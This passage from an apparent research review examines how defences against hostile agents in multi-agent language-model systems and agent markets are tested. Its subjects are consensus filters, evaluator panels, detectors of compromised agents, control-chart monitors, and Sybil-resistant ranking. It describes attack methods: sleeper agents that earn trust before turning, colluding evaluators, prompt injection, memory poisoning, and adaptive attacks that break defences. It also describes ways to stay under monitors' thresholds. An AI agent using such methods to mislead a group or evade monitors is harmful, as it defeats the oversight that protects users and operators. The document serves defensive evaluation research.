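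Validity is harder to guarantee in this game. Suppose nine agents start with different numbers, and one agent is Byzantine but acts exactly like an honest one. The group cannot tell from the messages whether the number it selects came from an honest agent. No protocol can therefore guarantee valid consensus as Berdoz and colleagues define it, even against one attacker. A random draw would still select an honest agent's number eight times out of nine.

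### Filtering out extreme proposals

Several researchers have placed a conventional protocol around the models. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a game similar to Berdoz and colleagues' with 15 honest agents, all running on a small Llama model. Before an honest agent sees the last round's proposals, a filter removes the *B* lowest and *B* highest numbers, where *B* is the number of Byzantine agents. With two or four attackers, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs without the filter, depending on the setting, and in 90% to 100% with it. Each percentage comes from only ten runs.

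The attackers were told to push the numbers towards the top or bottom of the range and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that the filter removes extreme proposals by construction, and that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. The filter kept working against attackers that pushed towards the extremes even when more than a third of the agents were Byzantine.

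The filter also helped in a group without attackers. Removing the six lowest and six highest numbers raised that group's agreement rate from 60% to 100%, apparently because a narrower range of proposals made coordination easier. A test of such a filter should therefore include a run without attackers, so that this effect is not mistaken for resistance to attack. Anand and Pappas count any shared number as "valid consensus", whoever proposed it, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

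### Scoring answers with a panel

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a protocol for questions with a correct answer. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The protocol combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. The fault model allows Byzantine agents to stay silent, send conflicting messages and collude, but assumes that messages arrive within a known time. A broadcast protocol ensures that all evaluators receive the same answers.

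DecentLLMs selected the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park report 64 for a method in which a leader's answer needs two-thirds of the agents' votes, and 50 for one in which it needs a majority. They estimated these two figures without running the protocols, by assuming that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down the list in the first case (fourth of nine) and halfway down in the second (fifth). The comparison shows that the evaluators' rankings contain useful information, but it does not show how often a real leader would propose a mediocre answer.

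Jo and Park tested resistance to attack on one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added Byzantine evaluators that gave full marks to a hostile worker and zero to everyone else. The protocol selected a correct answer with up to six attackers but chose the hostile worker's answer with seven. Eight of the 15 evaluators were still honest, so an honest majority was not enough, although Jo and Park elsewhere describe it as sufficient.

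This probably happens because each evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force. Seven attackers that give identical scores all pull towards the same point. The eight honest evaluators disagree about the five criteria, so they pull in slightly different directions, and their combined force can be weaker than the attackers'.

A simple alternative would have been to add up each evaluator's scores on the five criteria and take the ordinary median of the totals. In Jo and Park's table, no honest evaluator gave the hostile worker more than 39 out of 100 or the best worker less than 66. Under this rule, seven attackers could have raised the hostile worker's score only to 39 and lowered the best worker's only to 66, and the best worker would have tied for first place with another correct worker. One question is too little to show that this rule is better in general,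 but it does show that the choice of median can matter as much as the number of attackers.

### Letting each agent judge its neighbours

In Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers instead of using the confidence that agents report. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own, where *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours it is meant to withstand. It then revises its answer using those that remain. In the experiments, agents repeated this for six rounds, which takes 91 model calls per question in a group of seven.

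On the competition problems with three liars, a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 10% under the confidence rule. However, the four honest agents were right on every problem before they communicated, so a majority vote of all seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%. In this experiment, the protocol limited the harm from communication but did not improve on voting without communication.

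It was more useful when the honest agents had something to learn from one another. On 500 mathematics problems, with one attacker in a fully connected group of seven, the two weaker honest agents improved from 42% to 55% accuracy, and the four stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

The attack in these experiments was a much harder test of the confidence rule than of Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores reported confidence. False reports of confidence couldn't affect it, so it faced only a weak model's wrong answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of hostile behaviour and that their protocol depends on agents being able to recognise a correct answer. A comparably hard test of their protocol would give the attacker a strong model and have it write wrong solutions that the other agents are likely to score highly.

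## Giving the attacker a budget and letting it adapt

Most simulated attackers follow a plan the researcher fixed before the run. A real attacker can watch what happens, drop what fails and repeat what works. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, showed how much this difference matters for reputation systems. Designers often tested these systems on sellers that cheated at random, so Kerr and Cohen wrote sellers that cheated strategically.

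Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on each sale with 50% probability, and a third used the strategy under test. They tested five reputation systems, including one of their own, under favourable conditions in which buyers always reported honestly and could consult all the other buyers. Strategic sellers still cheated successfully, even without knowing which system the market used. One weakness was that buyers found out only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, so a seller could make many dishonest sales before its reputation fell. A seller that cheats at random benefits from this delay only by accident, so testing with random cheaters reveals little about this weakness.

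### From a fixed script to the best response

An attacker with a fixed script, like those in the 20,000 trials of Aegis, does the same thing whatever the mechanism does. A researcher can make the test harder by giving the attacker knowledge of the mechanism, feedback on its attempts, a goal, a budget, and a way to search for the behaviour that best serves that goal. If the mechanism withstands the attack, the conclusion depends on how much of this the researcher gave the attacker.

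| What the simulated attacker does | What the mechanism's success supports |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script | It withstands that script |
| Follows a script written to evade the mechanism | It withstands the evasions that the researcher thought of |
| Changes its behaviour after seeing ranks, scores or bans | It withstands that way of learning from that feedback |
| Searches for the most profitable behaviour within a budget | It withstands whatever that search can find at that cost |
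| Anything the model allows, in a mathematical proof | It withstands every such attack if the assumptions hold |

The simulated attacker should aim for profit or harm, because one that only tries to avoid detection can succeed by never cheating. Its budget can limit money, identities, time and the number of attempts before a ban, and should also limit information. If a market publishes its rankings but keeps suspicion scores private, a simulated attacker that reads those scores is stronger than a real one.

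How much the attacker has to know is a useful result. *DART*, a 2010 testbed for reputation models by Salehi-Abari and White, grades vulnerabilities this way. A vulnerability is low-level if the attack works only for some settings of the model and the attacker has to know them. It is medium-level if the attack works for any settings but the attacker still has to know them, and high-level if the attack works without that knowledge. Keeping the settings secret can help only against low-level and medium-level vulnerabilities.

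A proof about scripted attackers may not cover adaptive ones. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents that alternate between good and bad behaviour can exploit four kinds of trust model indefinitely if they choose the right cycle length. They also proved that no single cycle length works indefinitely against a fifth model. That leaves open whether an attacker could defeat the fifth model by varying its cycle length over time.

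### Why a weak search makes a mechanism look strong

A researcher can only report the best attack that a search found. Suppose 1% of the strategies open to a cartel would get past the market's detector. A researcher who tries 20 strategies at random has an 82% chance of missing all the successful ones. For a second researcher who tries 300, the chance is 5%. If neither finds a successful strategy, both might report that the detector withstood an attacker that searched for weaknesses, but only the second had a good chance of finding one.

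Three checks help to show whether a search was strong enough:

- The researcher can run it on a mechanism with a known flaw. If it misses that flaw, it could miss others.
- The adaptive attacker should do at least as well as every fixed script it could have copied.
- The researcher can raise the budget until the attacker stops improving. If the attacker is still improving at the largest budget, the mechanism's true performance is probably worse than the reported one.

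Tests of defences for single language models show how much it can matter whether the attacker adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). If the designers of such defences had used automated attacks at all, they had typically used a general-purpose algorithm without adapting it to the defence.

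*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences for agents. Some defences that stopped most of the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, the comparison used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the 50% is not an estimate for all cases.

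Some defences hold up much better. The one in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed test and 87% when another language model adapted the attacks to it. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise a forbidden action succeeded. Twelve failed attacks alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, but the design also has a formal guarantee that untrusted text cannot authorise actions.

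A later, harder test does not make a defence's original result false. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests published defences with attacks that target the quantity each defence computes. It presents its results as coming from a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers.

### Three detectors and one set of attacks

Researchers often reuse attacks from earlier papers, for example when they test detectors of compromised language-model agents. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that converts each agent's reply into a list of numbers. It combines this list with averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group, then flags the agents that differ most from the rest. It learns from normal conversations and artificially distorted versions of them, so it needs no examples of real attacks.

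*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes XG-Guard, a detector that also learns from normal conversations but examines individual words as well as whole replies. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents the attacker directly controls from honest agents that the controlled ones have misled. Its detector needs labelled examples of both.

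All three papers follow the attack set-up of G-Safeguard, an earlier detector. The set-up consists of prompt injection based on three public question sets, tool attacks from the InjecAgent collection, and memory attacks, which plant false records in what an agent remembers or looks up. Two of the papers, *BlindGuard* and the one on XG-Guard, also share several authors.

Reusing attacks makes detectors easier to compare. Pan and colleagues ran BlindGuard and XG-Guard on the same six sets of attacks; BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.94 and XG-Guard's from 0.87 to 0.996. But good results from three papers that use the same attacks are not independent confirmations, because later designers know which attacks earlier detectors missed and can design for those. A weakness that none of the attacks exploits also stays hidden in all three papers.

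Results also vary a lot between attacks in the set. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, INFA-Guard cut the share of agents that misbehaved or gave wrong answers from 67.5% to 2.1% under tool attacks. Under prompt injection with common-sense questions, it cut the share from 59.3% to 23.3%. An average over the set therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the set contains.

Papers that reuse earlier attacks can also reuse other assumptions. Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in their tests, and BlindGuard flagged exactly three. Pan and colleagues also flagged three. If only one agent were compromised, this rule would flag at least two honest agents, and if none were, it would flag three. When Miao and colleagues instead flagged every agent above a fixed score, the attacks' success rate was five or six percentage points higher in three of eight settings than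 when BlindGuard flagged exactly three.

### Leaving a kind of attack out of the training data

A detector trained and tested on the same kind of attack may have learned features specific to that attack, such as its typical phrasing. A researcher can check for this by testing the detector on a kind of attack left out of its training data. Miao and colleagues trained on data from the prompt-injection experiments and tested on memory attacks. The table compares the results with those from their main test on the same memory attacks. Each range covers four arrangements of the network.

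| Detector | AUC in the main test | AUC after training without memory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.94–0.96 | 0.60–0.64 |
| BlindGuard | 0.73–0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |

G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the attack was new. BlindGuard never trains on real attacks, so its performance stayed about the same, as expected. An operator would therefore do better with G-Safeguard if they expect familiar attacks and with BlindGuard if they expect new ones, although an AUC below 0.8 still means many mistakes.

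The experiment covers only one of three possible combinations, since a researcher could train on any two of the three kinds of attack and test on the third. Even if all three tests were run, the omitted attack would be new only to the detector, because the researchers knew about it when they designed the detector. In this experiment, the omitted attack also used the same questions as some of the training data.

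Leaving an attack out also doesn't make the attacker adaptive. Miao and colleagues tested adaptation separately, with a prompt rewritten to make compromised agents' replies look more normal. BlindGuard's AUC was 0.76 to 0.84 on the rewritten prompt, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 on the original. But in two of the four arrangements, the rewritten attack was slightly easier to detect, so even an attacker that could choose between these two prompts would have done better than by always using the rewritten one. The attacker they tested knew how the detector worked but got no feedback and didn't search for better prompts. A harder test would let it try many versions, see how suspicious each one looked, and keep those that still misled the group.

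### Attackers that behave well before they turn

Some attackers earn trust first and misuse it later. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) tests this "sleeper" attack and four others on a simulated network of 16 connected devices, five of them malicious. Each device has a trust score based on its record, and the system flags it as malicious if the score falls below 0.45. Devices with high scores are more likely to help approve transactions.

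Padia and colleagues compared three learning programs. Each program can only raise, lower or keep the fraction of devices that approve transactions, which affects trust scores indirectly, and none flags devices directly. One program stores what it has learned in a table, one uses a neural network, and one gives every device its own learner. The accompanying table shows their F1 scores and some of the attack settings that the researchers fixed in advance.

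| Attack | Fixed in advance | Table | Neural network | One learner per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disruption | Attack probability of 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Collusion | One attack every two steps | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive | Choice of five strategies | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byzantine | Four identities per attacker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sleepers | Attack starts in round 25 of 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

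Flagging all 16 devices would give an F1 score of 0.48, so a score of 0.50 is hardly better, and the scores against sleepers are much worse. Once the sleepers began attacking, the system classified the honest devices as malicious while the sleepers kept their good reputations.

The sleepers followed a fixed script and turned in the same round whatever the defence was doing. They still defeated all three programs, so the failure is convincing, at least for this simulated system. Padia and colleagues note that sleepers that chose when to turn could do even more damage. They also report F1 scores of 0.8 to 1.0 before the sleepers turned, which is puzzling because devices that behave perfectly should have had high trust scores and not been flagged.

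The perfect scores against the adaptive attacker are less convincing. This attacker tried five strategies and increasingly chose those that had worked best. In one, malicious devices raised each other's trust, much as in the collusion attack. An attacker that searched well should therefore have done about as much damage as the colluders, but the neural network scored 1.00 against the adaptive attacker and 0.68 against the colluders. The program with one learner per device also did better against the adaptive attacker than against random disruption. Either the attacker chose badly or its strategies were too weak. Padia and colleagues set the strength of each attack separately, aiming for pressure that was "challenging but not overwhelming", and the scores depend on those settings.

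They conclude that separate learners are better against collusion, based on scores of 0.85 and 0.68. In a network this small, that gap amounts to only a few devices. If a program catches all five attackers, two false alarms give an F1 score of 0.83 and five give 0.67. All the experiments used one random seed, so another run might reverse the order. The programs also learned from rewards based on the true labels, which a real network would not have.

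### Attack cost as an alternative to detection rate

A researcher can measure how much an attacker must spend to reach a goal, rather than how many attackers a mechanism catches. An operator can compare this cost with what the attacker stands to gain, without having to guess how many attackers there are. The cost can be very low. Ramji and co-authors cite a figure of $0.0027 for manipulating a median reputation in one registry of agents.

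A search for the cheapest attack gives only an upper limit on the true minimum cost. A lower limit requires a proof.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a proof and a trace-driven simulation in *Anduin*. They did the work at Circle Research, part of the company that issues USDC, the digital currency used for most of the payments they studied. Their data cover 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The median payment was one cent.

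### Why extra identities do not help

Anduin ranks sellers for each buyer separately. It starts from the sellers the buyer has already paid, which Ramji and colleagues call known providers. To find new sellers, it looks at those providers' other customers and the sellers those customers have paid.

Each link's capacity is the amount paid. A seller's score is its maximum flow, the most that could pass along all its routes at once without exceeding any link's capacity. Ramji and colleagues recommend a version that multiplies the capacity of the link from the buyer to a known provider by the number of that provider's other customers who have paid the new seller.

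An attacker can create any number of accounts and have them pay its own seller. This costs only transaction fees, because the money comes back. A payment to someone else's service costs the full amount. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's seller. Every route to that seller then passes through one of the attacker's accounts.
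2. An account is on a route only if it has paid a known provider, and the capacity of that link is the amount it paid.
3. The flow cannot exceed the combined capacity of these links. If the attacker's accounts have paid *m* dollars to known providers in total, the score is at most *m*.

The number of accounts does not appear in the bound. Spending $100 through a thousand accounts allows no higher score than $100.

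For example, suppose a buyer has paid one provider $4. Two other customers have paid that provider $8 and $1, and each has paid an honest new seller the same amount as they paid the provider. The buyer's link counts twice, for a capacity of $8, while the links to the two customers have a combined capacity of $9. The seller's score is the smaller of the two, 8, and an attacker has to spend at least $8 at the known provider to match it.

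In this case, collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation method, would count only how many of the provider's other customers have paid the new seller. Three fake accounts would outnumber the two real customers. Each fake account needs two tiny payments, so at the average fee of 1.7 cents per payment, the attack costs about 10 cents.

### What the 20% covers

Ramji and colleagues measured these costs on real data. They took 90 days of payments, added a fake seller and as many fake buyers as the attack needed, and calculated the minimum cost of reaching a given rank. They did this for 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in total. They left out the other buyers, more than 135,000, because those buyers did not pay an established seller that was new to them within 30 days and so made no later choice to check the rankings against.

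| Goal of the attack | Collaborative filtering | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 (0.9% of their spend) | $8,259 (20%) |
| Top five for all 813 buyers | $138 (0.3%) | $1,661 (4%) |
| First place for the largest buyer | $1.86 (0.01%) | $291 (2.3%) |

Anduin made the attack on all 813 buyers 23 times as expensive, with almost no loss of accuracy. In 22.8% of cases, its top-ranked seller was the new seller that the buyer paid next, compared with 23.2% for collaborative filtering.

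The 20% figure applies only to winning first place for every buyer, and an attacker with a budget would probably not choose that goal. First place for the 79 largest buyers, who account for 91% of the spending, costs $5,490, or 15% of what they spent. Adding the other 734 buyers costs another $2,769, about 74% of what those buyers spent. The largest buyer alone spent $12,612, so paying $291 to be first for that buyer could be a good investment.

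The attacker's goal can change which ranking method is more expensive to attack. If the market ranks sellers by their number of customers, reaching first place costs $217,539, far more than under Anduin. But reaching the top 25 costs $310, compared with $554 under Anduin.

### When the bound does not apply

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. If the attacker owned the provider in the example, it would get the $8 back, and matching the honest seller would cost about 7 cents in fees. The danger is greatest with providers that the buyer has used heavily. If the buyer had paid the provider only one cent, the attacker would need 800 accounts and about $27 in fees to reach a score of 8, even if it owned the provider. An attacker that didn't own the provider would also have to spend $8 there.

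The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's seller. Ramji and colleagues justify this by saying such a payment would reflect genuine service, not manipulation. But a sleeper could serve honest customers well until they had created enough routes, and then start to cheat. Those routes would cost it nothing and might earn it a profit. The simulation does not cover this case, because the fake seller starts without any honest customers.

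The attacker also doesn't necessarily lose the money it pays to known providers, because it receives a service in return. A company that already buys $8,000 of data from popular providers could make those purchases through the accounts that support its own seller, paying only fees on top. Another run could estimate how much this matters by giving the attacker a real large buyer's purchases and counting only what it spends beyond them.

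## Modelling the honest agents

Detection rates depend on the honest agents as much as on the attackers, because the operator has to set the alarm threshold high enough to spare most honest agents. Suppose honest agents in the market complete ten jobs a day on average, colluders average 14 by hiring one another, and a detector flags the busiest agents. Job counts in both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one job for the colluders, and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the honest agents' standard deviation is also one job, the threshold is 12.3 jobs and the detector catches 95% of the colluders. If the honest agents' standard deviation is two jobs, the threshold rises to 14.7 and the detector catches only 26%, although the colluders behave as before.

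Honest agents in a simulation can easily be too alike, since the simplest way to create 80 of them is to write one and copy it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, report on a workshop of 25 experts who build simulators for training automated network defenders. They consider simulated ordinary users as important as simulated attackers. Without such users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that also disrupt normal traffic.

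### The DARPA evaluations

The best-known case of overly regular honest behaviour comes from computer networks. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, compared intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for attacks. Real traffic would have exposed private data, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic to resemble that of an Air Force base and added attacks to it.

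In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on its artificial traffic as often as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless data, such as floods of packets from faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any. The artificial traffic also seemed too light. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. These objections did not prove the results wrong, but McHugh argued that the experimenters were responsible for showing that the artificial setting had not affected the results.

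Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much it could matter. They built a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection, records which of the 256 possible values occurred in attack-free training data, and raises an alarm at any new value. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's internet address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four of the 18 systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

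The detector did so well because the training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses. At least 227 of the 256 possible values therefore never appeared in training, so an attack from a random address had at least an 89% chance of setting off an alarm. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, 45% of which appeared in only one connection. When they mixed that server's traffic into the training and test data, the detector caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, presumably because every value now occurred in training.

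Other differences came from the way the laboratory had produced the attacks. Attack packets often had a counter value one lower than that of normal packets, probably because the attack packets came from a different machine. Agent simulations can have the same flaw if, for example, a script writes the attackers' messages and a language model writes everyone else's. The collusion detectors that responded to an instruction in the prompt had picked up a similar cue.

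Mahoney and Chan's mixed data had weaknesses too. The real traffic came from one server and contained at least 33 suspicious requests of its own. The original data stayed in use for years, and *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes them as widely used even though researchers knew about the artefacts.

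### Replacing the model with a rule

Using language models as the honest agents can make their behaviour more varied, but it limits how many runs a researcher can do. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) therefore uses language models for some experiments and a simple rule for the rest.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks a number over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. In Helm and colleagues' version, the number summarises how a group of agents answers a set of questions. Their main simulation had five agents that questioned one another and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed over time, such as the weather. One agent could be a sleeper, which from step 400 answered a growing share of questions, up to 75%, with a fixed phrase.

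They wanted 100 runs for each of three cases: no attacker, a sleeper that reached its peak in 100 steps, and one that took 800. With five agents that each ask five questions per step, a run of 1,200 steps needs 30,000 model calls, and 300 runs need nine million, not counting the monitor's questions.

Under the rule that replaced the model, an agent gives the answer it finds in its memory, or "I don't know" if it finds none. If it finds the sleeper's phrase stored as an answer to the question, it repeats the phrase with probability 0.8, because real models had repeated it about 80% of the time. In the published version, the agents repeat it more often than that, because in the other 20% of cases the agent gives the newest stored answer to the question, which may also be the phrase.

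Helm and colleagues checked the rule by comparing a simulation that used it with one that used real models. They found the agents' behaviour over time "qualitatively similar" and the accuracy of their answers nearly identical. They do not report comparing how often the monitor raised an alarm, which the 300 runs measured.

Agents that follow this rule cannot notice that the phrase is nonsense, warn one another or stop asking the sleeper. They are as likely to repeat a plausible lie as an absurd one, although the 0.8 comes from a single phrase. Each repetition is also a new random draw, whereas the real agents used a setting that makes a model answer the same prompt in nearly the same way every time. If a real agent always rejects the phrase for one question in five, 20% of its answers are still free of the phrase after five exposures. With five independent draws at 0.8, only 0.03% would be.

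The extra runs were still useful because a handful could not have shown how close the slow sleeper was to no attacker. When the alarm limits were five standard deviations from the average, the slow sleeper set off hardly more alarms than no attacker, while the fast one caused a clear spike. If a monitor raises an alarm in half of all runs, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten runs and 10 points with 100.

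Helm and colleagues' runs with real models also show that the choice of monitor depends on how honest agents behave. When agents kept their first answer to each question, the group soon stopped changing, so a monitor with fixed limits should detect even a small disturbance. The group kept drifting when agents updated their answers, and fixed limits then produced repeated false alarms. Limits based on the last 200 steps avoided most of these, but they also adjusted to the slow sleeper. A simulation whose honest agents never update their answers would therefore favour fixed limits.

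A researcher who uses such a rule can first do a few runs with real models to measure how often agents repeat several kinds of false answer, then run the rule with different probabilities, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the monitors rank in the same order each time, the exact probability matters little.

### Ten votes that count as two

All the honest agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation ran on the same model with the same prompt. Such agents tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens any defence that counts votes. The error correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they always err together.

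*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what correlated votes are worth. If each of *n* independent votes is right with probability *p*, the variance of their average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of *r* between every pair multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The *n* votes are therefore as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10/5.5, or about 1.8 votes. Adding more agents can never raise the number above 1/*r*, which is two in this case.

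Suppose that ten honest and three hostile agents decide by majority vote whether a seller has cheated, and that each honest agent is wrong in 10% of cases. The hostile agents get a false verdict whenever at least four honest agents are wrong. If the honest agents err independently, this happens in 1.3% of cases. If all ten copy a single verdict half the time and err independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it happens in 5.6%. A simulation in which each honest agent makes its own random mistakes would leave out this correlation and make voting look safer than it is.

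### How correlated language models are

Using different models for the honest agents only partly prevents them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

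Other researchers have measured *r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on general knowledge, mathematics and science. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models from three companies made stock-trading calls. The effective votes in Chen's two rows below come from applying the formula to the published correlations.

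| Study | Models | Questions | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen | 15 | Mostly easy | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Chen | 15 | Harder | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | Trading calls | 0.96 | 1.03 |

A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72% of the sentence pairs. If the models had erred independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. But an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be on pairs where the answer is debatable.

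A simulation has to model the correlation between honest agents' errors, not between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations, but bases this on how often their verdicts agreed. By that measure, five perfect models would count as a single evaluation because they would always agree.

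Pairing models from different families has a similar limit. Suppose two monitors check the same claims and accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one of their tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each monitor accepts 10% of false claims, switching one monitor to a different family lowers the chance that both accept a false claim from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the new monitor is slightly worse and accepts 15%, the chance is 4.3%, so the switch gains nothing. Gorbett and colleagues found about as little benefit in practice when they judged claims with simple classifiers that read the models' activations. Mixing families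 reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

### The same correlation, different majorities

Knowing *r* is not enough to determine how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with a group whose members sometimes all copy one verdict and otherwise decide independently. Eleven agents that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 1.8 votes. If they copy one verdict half the time, the majority is right in 81% of cases. If the questions instead differ in difficulty, so that nearly all agents are right on some and nearly all are wrong on others, the probability model used in *Unanimously Bullish* gives a majority that is right in only 72% of cases, hardly more often than a single agent.

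Real models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

A simulation that uses little compute can include such failures if the researchers first record the answers of several real models to a large set of tasks. Each rule-based agent uses one model's recorded answers. When all the models fail a task, all the agents fail it too, and nobody has to choose a value for *r*.

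Shared models also affect detectors that flag whichever agents differ most from the rest. If 76 of 80 honest agents run on one model and four on another, those four may look more suspicious than attackers that run on the common model.

### Are language-model agents realistic participants?

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations in which language models play people. Many of the studies relied only on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately show that their simulation's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose (operational validity). Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation harder than it was when agents followed simple rules. It is hard to find out why a model acted as it did, the same input can produce different outputs, and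 a model may reproduce events from its training data when the researcher wants to see them emerge from the agents' interactions.

Agent networks are easier to simulate in one respect, because a simulated agent can run on the same language model as a deployed one. But the researcher still has to invent what the owners contribute, such as goals, instructions, tools and budgets. If a language model invents these, the owners may be too similar. Reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that simulated people tend towards an "average persona", and that most studies of the question report less variation among simulated people than among real ones. Attackers would stand out among eighty honest agents with near-identical owners, much as 29 addresses did in the DARPA data.

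The requirements for operational validity depend on the simulation's purpose. A simulation for testing a detector needs honest agents whose suspicion scores have a realistic spread, especially at the top, where the threshold lies, but the agents' conversations don't need to be believable. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a market with 80 honest agents has on average 0.8 agents above the threshold. Rerunning the same 80 agents a hundred times mostly shows how the few unusual agents among them behave, so generating many different honest populations is better.

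### Varying the honest population

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking whether a result holds when the simulation is changed. For the honest agents, four changes are especially useful.

A researcher can run the honest agents first on one model, then on several from the same company, then on models from different companies. The attackers should use the same mix, so that a detector cannot identify them by their model.

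**Tasks.** On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel of nine beat the best single model by 72.0% to 71.8%. On another, the best single model won by 84.2% to 77.7%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a single model also beat a vote of 15 models, by 90.5% to 84.3%. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Chen's tests on graduate-level science, shared failures became more common when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions.

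The honest agents should include newcomers, very busy agents, and agents that stay silent for weeks. Some should also change their behaviour as they learn, because such changes set off the false alarms in Helm and colleagues' fixed-limit monitor.

**Network size.** Helm and colleagues used their rule to simulate up to 100,000 agents. With 500 questions, ten slow sleepers and about nine contacts per agent, the sleepers' phrase reached every honest agent in a network of 100 but only 1% of them in a network of 100,000. With 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every honest agent at every network size. Whether a larger network was safer therefore depended on how many questions the agents discussed.

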